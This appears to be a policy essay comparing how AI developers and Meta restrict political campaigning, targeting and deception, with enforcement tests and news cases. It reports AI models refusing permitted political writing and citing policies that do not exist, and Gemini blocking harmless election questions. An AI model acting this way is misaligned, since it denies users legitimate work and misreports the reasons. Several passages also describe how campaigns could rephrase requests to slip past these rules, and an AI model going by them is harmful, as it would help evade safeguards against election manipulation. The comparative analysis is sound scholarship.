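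For every 100 undeclared ads that Facebook flagged as political worldwide, it missed about 161 other undeclared ads that were political. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. In some countries, it missed ads from clearly political pages at up to 53 times the American rate. Advertisers also kept running undeclared political ads in the United States during Facebook's temporary ban on political ads.

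These error rates apply only to undeclared ads. Advertisers declared most political ads voluntarily, so the whole system worked better than the rates suggest. But an AI developer usually has no declarations, so for nearly every request its classifiers would have to detect political content without them, which was the harder part of Facebook's task.

More recent work suggests that Meta still has trouble finding political ads. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with Hungarian researchers, reports that social media platforms systemically failed to handle political ads and coordinated fake activity during Hungary's April 2026 election. In July, Euronews' *Παρά την απαγόρευση, χιλιάδες πολιτικές διαφημίσεις εμφανίζονται στα social media* (2026) reported that thousands of political ads were appearing despite the ban. Who Targets Me found a few hundred ads mentioning the main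 parties in Saxony-Anhalt, but few came from official campaigns and they reached few people. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians' ads were still running in Ireland in September, and that Meta rejected them when someone pointed them out.

Counting the ads that Meta failed to block is not enough to tell whether its detection has improved since 2022. A few hundred could be a small fraction of the ads that advertisers tried to place or most of them, depending on how many Meta rejected. The counts also leave out charities and businesses that Meta refused by mistake, since their ads never appeared.

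## OpenAI: a limit on campaign messages produced at scale

OpenAI started with a much broader rule than it has now. When it released ChatGPT in 2022, it barred political campaigns from using it, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the blog post *Inevitable, again?* (2023). In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum recalled that earlier rules even listed fundraising emails among the forbidden uses. A ban that broad is simple to state, but on its face it stopped a school board candidate from getting help with a two-minute speech.

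### How the wording changed

In March 2023 OpenAI narrowed the ban to the uses it considered riskiest. According to Engadget, these included producing high volumes of campaign material, aiming material at particular demographics, and building campaign chatbots. OpenAI also barred people from building products for campaigning or lobbying. After the New York Times asked about the rules, OpenAI revised them to specify that "generating high volumes of campaign materials" broke them. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning, but "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow".

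The model could now write the school board candidate's speech and a leaflet for the whole town, but not a version of the leaflet aimed at pensioners, because the rule prohibited targeted material, even a single copy.

Lobbying was harder to classify. OpenAI let FiscalNote, the data company whose press release it had objected to, offer ChatGPT only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". Semafor reported that one FiscalNote product, VoterVoice, helped well-funded Washington interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. Another, SmartCheck, used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, for example on subject lines and the number of links, and OpenAI did not object to it. Both products helped people put pressure on legislators by mass email, so the exception depended largely on who the customer was, and an industry group can organise a campaign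 that looks like a grassroots one.

OpenAI rewrote the rule in January 2024. As Mozilla (2024) quoted it, the policy now banned "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", and gave material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics" as an example. That sentence did not mention volume, so read literally, it ruled out the candidate's speech again. OpenAI's blog post from the same month suggested a narrower ban, which would not cover a candidate typing a request into ChatGPT because it applied to people who "build applications" for campaigning and lobbying. The ban would stay until the company knew how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

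The next version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), was shorter still. It took effect on 29 October 2025 and applied one set of rules to all the company's products. It banned any use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The clause appears in a list of ways to manipulate people, deceive them or exploit their vulnerabilities, alongside academic dishonesty and spam. It no longer mentioned demographics, and it left unclear whether a candidate could use the products to write a single speech.

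OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keeps the same words but links "political campaigning" to the help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. The help page limits the term to campaign messaging at scale and expressly allows speeches. This definition is OpenAI's largest change since 2023, but the policy's changelog has no entry for it. A customer who reads only the policy would still think that OpenAI bans all campaigning.

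OpenAI can also grant partners exceptions to the policy case by case, after considering who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they offer. Its example concerns national security and law enforcement, but the wording does not limit exceptions to those fields. A firm that sells software to one party's campaigns could in principle get permission that its competitor lacks.

### The 2026 definition

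The help page defines political campaigning as "the generation or distribution of scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The advocacy "may be direct or implied". The restriction applies to every user, including people with no connection to a campaign.

The rule covers generation or distribution, so either one alone is enough to break it. A campaign violates the rule if ChatGPT writes 300 versions of a message, even if volunteers post them by hand, or if an OpenAI agent sends out a message that staff wrote themselves. OpenAI separately forbids connecting messaging content to outside distribution tools, such as a mass-texting service.

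OpenAI gives no number for scale. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content or automates distribution", which is circular because it uses the word "scaled". The definition also leaves open whether scale refers to the number of different texts or the number of readers. These can differ widely, since a single email can go to 200,000 supporters, while 200 undecided neighbours might each get a different letter.

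The help page's examples suggest that both would break the rule, because they include campaign emails and individualised messages without giving a quantity. Read literally, though, the examples also cover a single email in which a volunteer asks a friend to vote for Garcia, which OpenAI probably doesn't intend. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use its tools for "everyday writing", but does not explain what counts as everyday writing.

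A numerical limit would be easy to evade. If OpenAI announced a limit of 500 messages, some customers would write 499, and others would open a second account. But without a number, a campaign manager has to guess how OpenAI will judge a batch of forty, the kind of guessing that worried the Supreme Court in *Buckley*. Applying the rule requires someone to weigh volume, format and automation together, even though it looks like a bright-line rule.

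The definition of campaign messaging covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it leaves out issue advocacy. An environmental group can ask for thousands of posts in favour of a carbon tax, and they don't count as campaign messaging unless a state puts a carbon tax on the ballot.

The environmental group may still violate the separate ban on lobbying, a term the help page does not define. In 2023, the group could have cited the exception for grassroots advocacy if it wanted a mass email asking residents to call their senators about a carbon tax bill. The current policy has no such exception. On the broadest reading, the ban would even cover a parent's letter asking a state legislator to fund school buses.

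Other rules can apply to issue messages when the sender is hiding something. In June 2026, OpenAI shut down China-linked operations including one it called "Data Center Bandwagon", which produced comments and comics about data centres, as Axios reported. The material supported no candidate, but OpenAI acted against it as a covert influence operation.

OpenAI's limit covers implied advocacy, so it avoids the weakness of the magic words test. It would apply to the 1996 ad against Bill Yellowtail if a group used ChatGPT to produce it in volume, even though the ad only asked viewers to call him. But OpenAI doesn't say how clear the implication has to be. It gives no rule for close cases and no test like the one Chief Justice Roberts offered.

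The omission matters less than it would in election law. A hospital charity might send a mass email saying that Senator Jones voted to close two clinics and asking readers to call her. Before 2010, American courts had to decide whether such a message was campaigning or lobbying, because that determined whether a corporation could pay for it. OpenAI bans both, so the charity gains little by showing that it only wanted to change the senator's vote.

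### What a person has to deliver

The help page gives examples of allowed and forbidden work, which pair up roughly as follows:

| Kind of work | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words for voters | Speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver | Campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls and push notifications |
| Slogans and online content | Slogans and themes that someone will deliver | Posts, comments and personalised ads |
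| Data | Analysis for budgets, policy and trends | Deciding which voter or donor should get which message |
| Contact with the public | Planning events and preparing staff briefings | Chatbots or agents that talk to voters, donors or reporters |

Most of these examples depend on whether a person delivers the words, and having someone check individualised or segmented messages before they go out is not enough. OpenAI says its limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". It also hopes that help with paperwork and research will free campaign workers to spend more time with voters.

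Requiring people to deliver the message limits volume somewhat, because a candidate can give only so many speeches in a day. But four hundred volunteers reading the same script over the telephone can reach as many voters as a robocall, and the help page appears to allow the script while forbidding the robocall. This favours campaigns with many volunteers. The distinction makes sense if OpenAI mainly wants people to stay involved in campaigning, but less sense if the concern is how many voters hear words that a model wrote.

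OpenAI's limit is hard to apply to television ads. The model would write only a thirty-second script for an actor to deliver, but OpenAI includes video in campaign messaging, and one ad can reach a million homes. Neither the help page nor the election statement settles whether a single widely broadcast ad is "scaled".

Unlike the limit on messages produced at scale, the help page's ban on fake endorsements, fake voter letters and fake comments doesn't depend on volume. Even one forged endorsement from a popular sheriff is clearly deceptive and could do harm.

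Since October 2026, OpenAI has had ChatGPT draw requested pictures of election interference as cartoons instead of refusing them, so that viewers are less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence. A satirist can still use these pictures to make a point about ballot stuffing, but can't get a realistic image.

### The Model Spec's rule on targeting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a different rule for the models themselves, which is not to produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI gives this rule "root" authority, its highest level, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. The models may produce political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience, unless it exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes.

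The rule's scope is uncertain. Suppose a campaign wants an honest leaflet explaining its candidate's pension plan to retired people. The leaflet targets a group and tries to influence it, but does not manipulate anyone, so the text of the rule would seem to allow it. OpenAI's commentary describes a broader restriction on "strategies and messaging targeted at specific audiences". In a similarly broad sample refusal in the Spec, the model declines content "intended to influence a specific demographic group's political views".

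The Spec's examples tend to support the wider reading. Some involve plain manipulation, such as a campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears of the Chinese Communist Party. But one forbidden request is only for ways to turn "Indian voters" against the government. There is no mention of a fear or weakness, and the audience is an entire electorate. The model should write a speech for Candidate X, even though that is also meant for an electorate. A user who learns this can leave out the word "Indian" and ask for a persuasive speech against the government.

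OpenAI's opening principles in the Spec reject both "targeted" and "scaled" manipulation, but the detailed rule for models deals only with targeting. Leaving scale to the usage policy is practical because a model writing one campaign email often has no information about how many others have been produced. The Spec describes a similar problem in a comment about spam and scams, where some violations depend on how people use content after the model has produced it. OpenAI handles these mainly "at a system level".

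The model also has little room to find out whether a user works for a campaign. Where intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the Spec's section on illicit behaviour tells it to assume good intentions and never to question users in order to decide whether to refuse. If OpenAI wanted to ask, it would probably have to do so when customers open an account.

Both documents forbid a candidate's message written to exploit one group of voters, but they differ on other cases, such as the email to every voter in a state and the letter on abortion bans. The Spec also describes the usage policies as banning "political messaging at scale", a phrase that would cover thousands of posts about a carbon tax, though the help page's definition doesn't cover them. The Spec's comment dates from October 2025, so OpenAI may not have updated it.

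### What tests and enforcement have found

In August 2023 the Washington Post found that OpenAI was not enforcing its targeting rule. The newspaper asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging "suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and a case to persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden, and ChatGPT wrote both. The first stressed economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family, and the second listed policies that would benefit young people in cities. Malfacini told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate work, such as disease-prevention campaigns or marketing for small businesses. It is hard for a classifier to tell such work from targeted campaigning, but less hard with these two prompts, because each named a candidate and an audience and asked for help winning votes.

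Mozilla got a similar result on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with the foundation, used an ordinary paid account to produce campaign ads for several types of American voter in about five minutes, without special prompting. McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had apparently not trained or instructed the model to refuse such requests, but acknowledged that monitoring might flag the account later.

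Both tests showed that the model would write forbidden text, but they could not show whether OpenAI would notice a campaign that used it to write such text thousands of times. OpenAI's current definition targets this large-scale use.

OpenAI did act that month against Delphi, whose chatbot Dean.Bot imitated Dean Phillips. The Verge called this OpenAI's first action against election misinformation, although the policy also banned campaigning that contained nothing false. A public chatbot named after a candidate is much easier to find than a consultant typing prompts into ChatGPT. Such a chatbot would also break the current rule, which forbids public-facing campaign chatbots however few people use them. The ban did not cover the open-source model that the super PAC reportedly planned to try next.

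The 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues and the Post's repeated fundraising requests in 2026 showed that newer models also complied unevenly. The Post also found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle, according to Slashdot. A subscription alone isn't evidence of a violation, because a campaign can lawfully use one for budgets and briefings. To find violations, OpenAI would have to look at what each account produced, and perhaps at where the output went.

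Model refusals have sometimes worked. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those editing requests helped OpenAI work out how large the effort was, which the refused request alone could not have revealed.

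Models also refuse political writing that their developers' rules seem to allow. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from five companies, including OpenAI, with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about places that restrict it. OpenAI's rules give little reason to refuse a single protest flyer for a general audience, because it is neither campaign messaging produced at scale nor targeted manipulation. The percentages are averages over all ten models, so they do not show how often OpenAI's models refused.

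Some models' refusals cited a policy against criticising named world leaders, but the same models then produced the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board found no sign that these policies existed, and warned that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. Users therefore have to read OpenAI's published rules to learn what it forbids. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but this is more useful to someone who has lost an account than to someone who received a puzzling refusal.

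### Political ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, and it defines political ads much more broadly than campaigning. *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads that take a side on politicians, parties, elections, government policy or "contested social issues". The environmental group can have ChatGPT write an ad for a carbon tax but cannot pay to show it in ChatGPT. OpenAI has said the ban applies to "this cycle", so it may change after the 2026 elections.

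The ban covers ads that encourage people to vote, even if they favour nobody. It also applies to government bodies, including their public service announcements. A county election office could not buy an ad giving its registration deadline, although ChatGPT provides such information free through a partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works.

OpenAI can apply a broad definition to ads more easily than to ordinary requests because it can review the finished ad, the page it links to and information about the advertiser before the ad runs. Most reviews are automated, and people handle some of the harder cases. Some ads are still difficult to classify. OpenAI lets licensed lawyers advertise immigration services but forbids ads that "meaningfully" refer to immigration as a sensitive social issue. An ad offering to stop a deportation could fit either description.

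OpenAI also keeps other companies' ads out of conversations that involve political advocacy or campaigning. Its systems therefore have to recognise such conversations, even when the user is doing nothing wrong. If they wrongly flag a conversation, OpenAI loses the revenue from an ad, whereas the same mistake in a system that refused requests could leave a student without an essay.

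## Anthropic: from a ban on advocacy to a ban on deception

Anthropic once told its customers not to use Claude for political advocacy of any kind. It now lets them campaign for a candidate, and apparently even tailor messages to individual voters, as long as they don't deceive anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, lists five versions of the company's usage policy since 2023. Four of them show how the rules changed:

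| In force from | Advocacy and lobbying | Targeting individual voters | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Forbidden to businesses | Forbidden to businesses | Forbidden |
| June 2024 | Forbidden to everyone | Forbidden as a form of advocacy | Forbidden |
| September 2025 | Allowed if truthful | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| November 2026 | Allowed if truthful | No separate rule | Forbidden, in more detail |

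### A ban that reached issues

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had a list of prohibited business uses, which barred businesses from creating "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and from political advocacy or lobbying. Anthropic didn't explain whether a candidate's committee or a charity counted as a business. A private person seemed free to ask for a letter to the editor, although separate rules against disinformation campaigns and misleading comments applied to everybody.

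In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it would merge its rules for businesses and individuals. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) describes the new wording on elections as a clearer definition of activities the company had "consistently prohibited". For individuals, the new wording looks more like an extension of the rules, because the old ban on advocacy was addressed only to businesses.

From 6 June 2024, Anthropic told all users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". This ban was broader than any of the American legal tests, which all depend on some link to a candidate or an election, because it also covered advocacy with no such link.

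Read literally, the rule forbade the student's essay in favour of a carbon tax, because the essay takes a position on a political issue. It made no difference that only a teacher would read it.

A neighbouring clause forbade lobbying, including direct communication with officials about legislation or regulation. American federal agencies normally must invite public comment before adopting a rule. If an agency proposed new food labels, a baker who used Claude to write a comment about their cost would have broken Anthropic's policy.

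Anthropic may not have meant to go that far. The heading above these clauses, "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections", suggests that it had organised efforts in mind. But the baker would have had to guess that, and the clause on lobbying explicitly mentioned regulatory agencies. The company also didn't define "political". An essay urging people to vaccinate their dogs could become political as soon as the town council proposed making vaccination compulsory.

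### Political writing allowed, targeting forbidden

Anthropic said it dropped the blanket ban in August 2025 because users had complained that it limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The company said the effect of AI-generated content on democratic processes was still a prominent risk, and that it would now forbid uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting".

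The policy that took effect that September allowed the student's essay, the baker's comment, and a candidate's speech. It forbade political movements that misrepresented their source or size, automated messages that hid their artificial origin, and lobbying material containing demonstrably false claims. It also forbade systematic requests for votes that could undermine election integrity, a clause that was hard to interpret because most of a campaign is asking for votes systematically.

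Rijo quotes the targeting rule as barring "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The rule applied to truthful messages as well as false ones, so it ruled out the campaign manager's ten thousand texts based on age, street and voting record. It probably allowed a leaflet for all the pensioners in a town, because writing one required no data about any particular pensioner. The broader reading of OpenAI's Model Spec would rule out the leaflet.

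The rule could still prohibit harmless work. Suppose a volunteer has a list of people who requested postal ballots but haven't returned them, and asks Claude to write each one a reminder with the address of the nearest drop box. This uses individual data to get votes cast, which fits the wording of the ban, but few people would want a developer to block it.

### The 2026 text

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections. Anthropic removed the clause on personalised targeting and the mention of targeted campaigning in the section's heading. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, says that most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules. Removing the targeting clause does more than clarify, because customers may now do something the old text forbade.

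Anthropic explained more fully why it added a section on deceptive campaigns. In a threat report the month before, it had reported finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

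Anthropic applies the new section to both political and commercial deception, so fake customers praising a restaurant break the same rule as fake residents praising a bill. Its reviewers therefore often don't have to decide whether a message is political, a question that caused Twitter, Meta and the EU so much trouble.

Taken together, the new section and the shorter one on democratic processes forbid users to:

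- misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials
- invent people, accounts, news outlets or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it
- send automated calls or messages to voters or officials at scale while concealing that they are automated
- spread false or misleading political information, including about candidates, policies and voting procedures
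- use deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting

The number of messages matters only in the rule on automated messages, and only if the sender conceals the automation. A campaign could therefore use Claude in two ways that OpenAI forbids. It could write an honest fundraising email to 200,000 supporters, or offer voters a chatbot as long as it told them they were talking to an AI system.

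These rules don't depend on whether a message is express or issue advocacy. If Citizens for Better Medicare, the front for drug manufacturers, asked Claude to write ads today, the request would break the rule on hidden sponsorship even if every claim about drug prices were true. An ad reading "Vote for Garcia on Tuesday", openly sponsored by Garcia's campaign, is plainly express advocacy but breaks none of the rules.

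The wording doesn't make clear whether a campaign has concealed anything if it signs its text messages but doesn't mention that an AI system wrote them. Anthropic expressly requires disclosure for chatbots but not for text messages. This suggests that silence is acceptable and that only an active pretence, such as signing with an invented volunteer's name, breaks the rule, though a cautious campaign would disclose the use of AI anyway.

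"Misleading" is even harder to apply. The ad about Congressman Ganske's twelve environmental votes could have described each vote accurately and still misled viewers, if its makers had picked the votes to suit their case. To decide whether it was misleading, someone would have to know the rest of Ganske's record and judge what viewers would infer. Anthropic has no equivalent of Chief Justice Roberts's rule that close cases are decided in the speaker's favor.

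Anthropic has also made enforcement easier to trigger. Rijo points out that the company used to act if it learned that a customer had violated the policy, and may now act if it suspects that the customer "may have" done so. It added warnings and partial limits to its list of responses, which already included suspension. A lower threshold makes some sense for rules about deception, because a propaganda office will not identify itself as one. It also gives honest groups with unusual habits, such as running several local campaigns from one account, more reason to worry.

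Anthropic also dropped automatically generated media content from its list of high-risk uses. Since 2024 it had required human review of such content and disclosure of the AI's role. An advocacy group could now publish a hundred automated articles a day under its own name without an editor reading them, although false articles would break the rules.

### Persuasive writing in Claude's constitution

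Anthropic describes how it wants Claude itself to behave in a document called a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. A persuasive essay that a user has asked for is not a sincere assertion, so Claude can argue for a carbon tax and then for repealing it without lying either time.

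Under the constitution, Claude should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. It should generally not volunteer its own opinions on contested political questions. Anthropic trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour, and includes an instruction to do so in every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app.

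This approach works well for the user, who asked for a one-sided essay and knows that it is one. The essay's eventual readers may not know this, and could take it for a neutral report or a letter from a neighbour. The honesty rules for Claude's own assertions do little to protect these readers. Anthropic relies instead on its other rules against helping people cause harm, and on its usage policy.

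### What the tests measured

In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One test used 300 harmful prompts, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. The appropriate response was to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is one mistake in 600 if each prompt counted once.

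Under the 2024 policy, customers were not allowed to ask for campaign content, but by April 2026 Anthropic's test penalised models for refusing to write it. The correct responses to the harmful half of the test also depend on the policy. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) lists voter profiling and targeting among the misuses Anthropic tested for. Anthropic ran the April 2026 test while its policy still forbade personalised targeting, so any requests for it among the 300 harmful prompts may need a different answer now.

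Scores this high also suggest that the prompts were fairly easy to classify. Anthropic had to label each one harmful or legitimate in advance, and for some requests nobody could do that from the text alone. Suppose a union organiser asks for forty letters to the editor supporting a transit levy, each in a different voice. The same request could come from an organiser whose forty members have agreed to read, correct and sign the letters, which is ordinary organising, or from one who plans to make up the names, which is astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

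Claude could ask who will sign the letters, but the dishonest organiser would lie. The test could not show whether the model treats real organisers fairly or how often it helps fake ones, whichever answer Anthropic marked as correct. It would be more informative to have several people independently label a set of difficult requests, and to report how the model handles the ones they disagree about.

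A harder test simulated influence operations in multi-turn conversations, following the step-by-step tactics a real operator might use. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Real operators can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success. One person's attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect repeated failures, so the true risk could be much lower or higher.

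Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without a person directing each step. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice. The result makes refusals more important, because the limits of the models' abilities now offer less protection.

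Data from real use suggest that few people ask for forbidden election material. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests that violated the election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which would be about five in a sample of 250,000.

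Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and that misuse remained rare. These findings are reassuring about ordinary users but less informative about organised deception, because a single operator can produce a great deal of material in a few conversations, and an analyst who came across the request for forty letters would not know whether to count it as misuse. The midterms also took place under the old policy, so Anthropic has yet to see how campaigns will use Claude in an American general election without the ban on targeting.

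### Truthful messages aimed at one voter

The 2026 policy seems to allow some personalized campaign messages that the 2025 policy forbade. Suppose a senator's campaign gives Claude a file on ten thousand voters and asks it to write each of them a different text message. A hunter receives one about the senator's vote against a gun bill, and a suburban mother receives one about the senator's vote for school safety grants. Every message is accurate, names the campaign, and discloses that an AI system wrote it.

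One objection is that accurate messages can still leave voters with a distorted picture. The hunter and the mother each learn the fact most likely to win them over and nothing about the other vote. If the senator made both claims in a television ad, opponents and reporters could compare them and respond, but they may never see the text messages. Claude also removes a practical limit, since few campaigns could afford to pay people to write ten thousand different messages.

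Anthropic's own earlier reasoning gives the objection some support. In 2025 the company said it wanted to prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". A truthful message can still be invasive. A voter may resent a text that uses their medical debts, even if it describes the senator's health plan correctly.

Other parts of the current policy would prohibit some of this. Anthropic forbids spam, deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation, and products that use manipulative techniques to impair decision-making. It also forbids tracking or targeting people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, including by analysing existing data. A campaign that searched voters' social media posts to find out what worried them would probably break that rule.

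Anthropic probably didn't intend the rule on tracking to bring back much of the old ban, though a broad reading might do so, because a voter's party registration is arguably an association. The rule is in a section about surveillance and policing, and it would be odd for the company to delete one ban on targeting while keeping another under a different heading. Its rule on compiling personal profiles for third parties applies only if the profiles serve some other forbidden use, and honest campaigning isn't forbidden.

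The best defence of the change is that tailoring is a normal part of persuasion and most of the harm comes from deception. Candidates talk to farmers about water and to students about rent, and volunteers adjust to whoever opens the door. If voters know who is addressing them and that a machine wrote the words, they can discount the message accordingly. The Supreme Court made a similar argument for disclosure in *Citizens United*.

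The old ban was also easy to evade, because Claude didn't need to see any individual's data. A campaign could sort voters in its own spreadsheet, ask Claude for a letter to "a renter worried about costs", and send it to the renters it had picked.

This is a convincing case against the old clause, which covered even harmless reminders. It is a weaker defence of the senator's texts, because the hunter can see from a label who sent the message but not what the campaign told other people. Anthropic could have replaced the ban with a condition, such as requiring consent before a campaign uses someone's personal data, as the EU does for targeted political ads online. That would have addressed the complaint about invasiveness and still let a campaign write individually to supporters who had agreed, but it would have ruled out most appeals to undecided strangers.

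## Google, Meta and xAI: refusing topics and licensing models

In December 2023, Google announced in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that it would limit which election questions its AI search and its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, would answer. It said it was doing this out of "an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

By March 2024 the limits applied in the United States and India (Field, *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*). 9to5Google reported that users who asked about an election got a stock reply that Gemini was "still learning how to answer this question" and a suggestion to try Google Search. In August Google extended the limits to AI summaries in Search, summaries of YouTube live chats, customised versions of Gemini called Gems, and image generation. On election day, Fortune (2024) found Gemini replying, "I can't help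 with responses on elections and political figures right now."

This was a bright-line rule based on subject, so Google did not need to decide whether a message urged a vote, how many copies the user wanted or whether a claim was true. But only Google knew where the line was. It said that it did not block every election question, and gave no examples of the ones it allowed, so a Gemini user had to ask a question to find out whether it was forbidden.

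The rule blocked many harmless questions. Gemini would not confirm that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, and Google told reporters that it avoided all election results worldwide, according to The Decoder. In July 2024, Gemini declined questions about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. A Google spokesperson said it was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

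*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an academic audit of chatbots, found that Google's Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, while ChatGPT applied little moderation to most of them. It also warned that chatbots tend to give wrong information when nothing checks their facts. That is the best defence of Google's caution, because a voter given the wrong polling date may miss the election, while one who gets no answer can look it up elsewhere.

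That defence doesn't extend to persuasive writing, because Google Search could give a voter the date but couldn't draft a school board candidate's speech. People who wanted persuasive text could also avoid the rule easily. A group could ask for a hundred posts in favour of a carbon tax without mentioning an election or a politician. A campaign could ask for an attack on "a councillor who closed two libraries" and add the name afterwards.

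### Gemini's election answers in 2026

Google kept the restrictions after the 2024 election, when other companies had dropped theirs, according to AIChief. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that by June 2026 Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, were answering election questions, although Google still left AI content out of its default results for them. In September, Google vice president Laurie Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, promised that Search and the Gemini app would give voters polling locations, registration deadlines and live results. Some of the data came from the nonprofit Democracy Works, which said in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) that the data would reach the Gemini app "soon".

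Google did not make the same change everywhere. The day after Richardson's post, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that in Brazil, Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and even the electoral calendar. Google described the restriction as global, which is hard to reconcile with what it had just told American voters.

In late October AI Mode went back to refusing in the United States. On 28 October users posted screenshots in which it named Trump as the winner in 2016 but referred questions about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's official results, according to *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026). The Gemini app named Biden as the 2020 winner when Katz tried it that day (*Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, 2026).

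Google blamed a "technical gap". AI Mode checks election answers against news coverage or Associated Press results for recent races and against historical records for older ones. Google said that neither check had covered the 2020 race or the 2022 Senate races. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guessed that AI Mode sent users elsewhere whenever the check failed. That would explain most of the refusals, but Google did not say why reporters who connected through Canada, France or Taiwan got a direct answer. AI Mode was naming Biden again by that evening.

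If Google's account is right, a check that did not depend on party still produced a lopsided result. Six days before the midterms, AI Mode confirmed Trump's victories but withheld the defeat he disputes. Molloy complained that nobody outside Google could tell whether this was a fault or a decision. If Google had published a list of the questions AI Mode should answer, users could at least have seen that it was breaking Google's own rule.

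### What the three companies' terms forbid

Google's contract terms are much narrower than Gemini's old refusals. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024, when the company reorganised the text but, according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, added no new rules. Meta has a separate policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, the latest of which is Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August. None of the three policies mentions political campaigning, the number of messages or voter targeting. The words that come closest to political content are these:

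| Rule | Operative words | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's refusals in 2024 | "elections and political figures" | Topic |
| Google's policy | "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" | Deception |
| Meta's Llama policy | "creation or promotion of disinformation" | Deception |
| SpaceXSI's policy | "Misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI" | Deception |

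In 2024, a campaign could comply with Google's contract and still find that Gemini would not discuss its candidate. Now that Gemini answers election questions, the policy matters more. A campaign may apparently use Gemini to write an honest email to 200,000 supporters, which OpenAI forbids with its own models. Richardson's post does not discuss campaign writing, but it offers campaigns training in "using AI responsibly", so Google seems to expect them to use AI.

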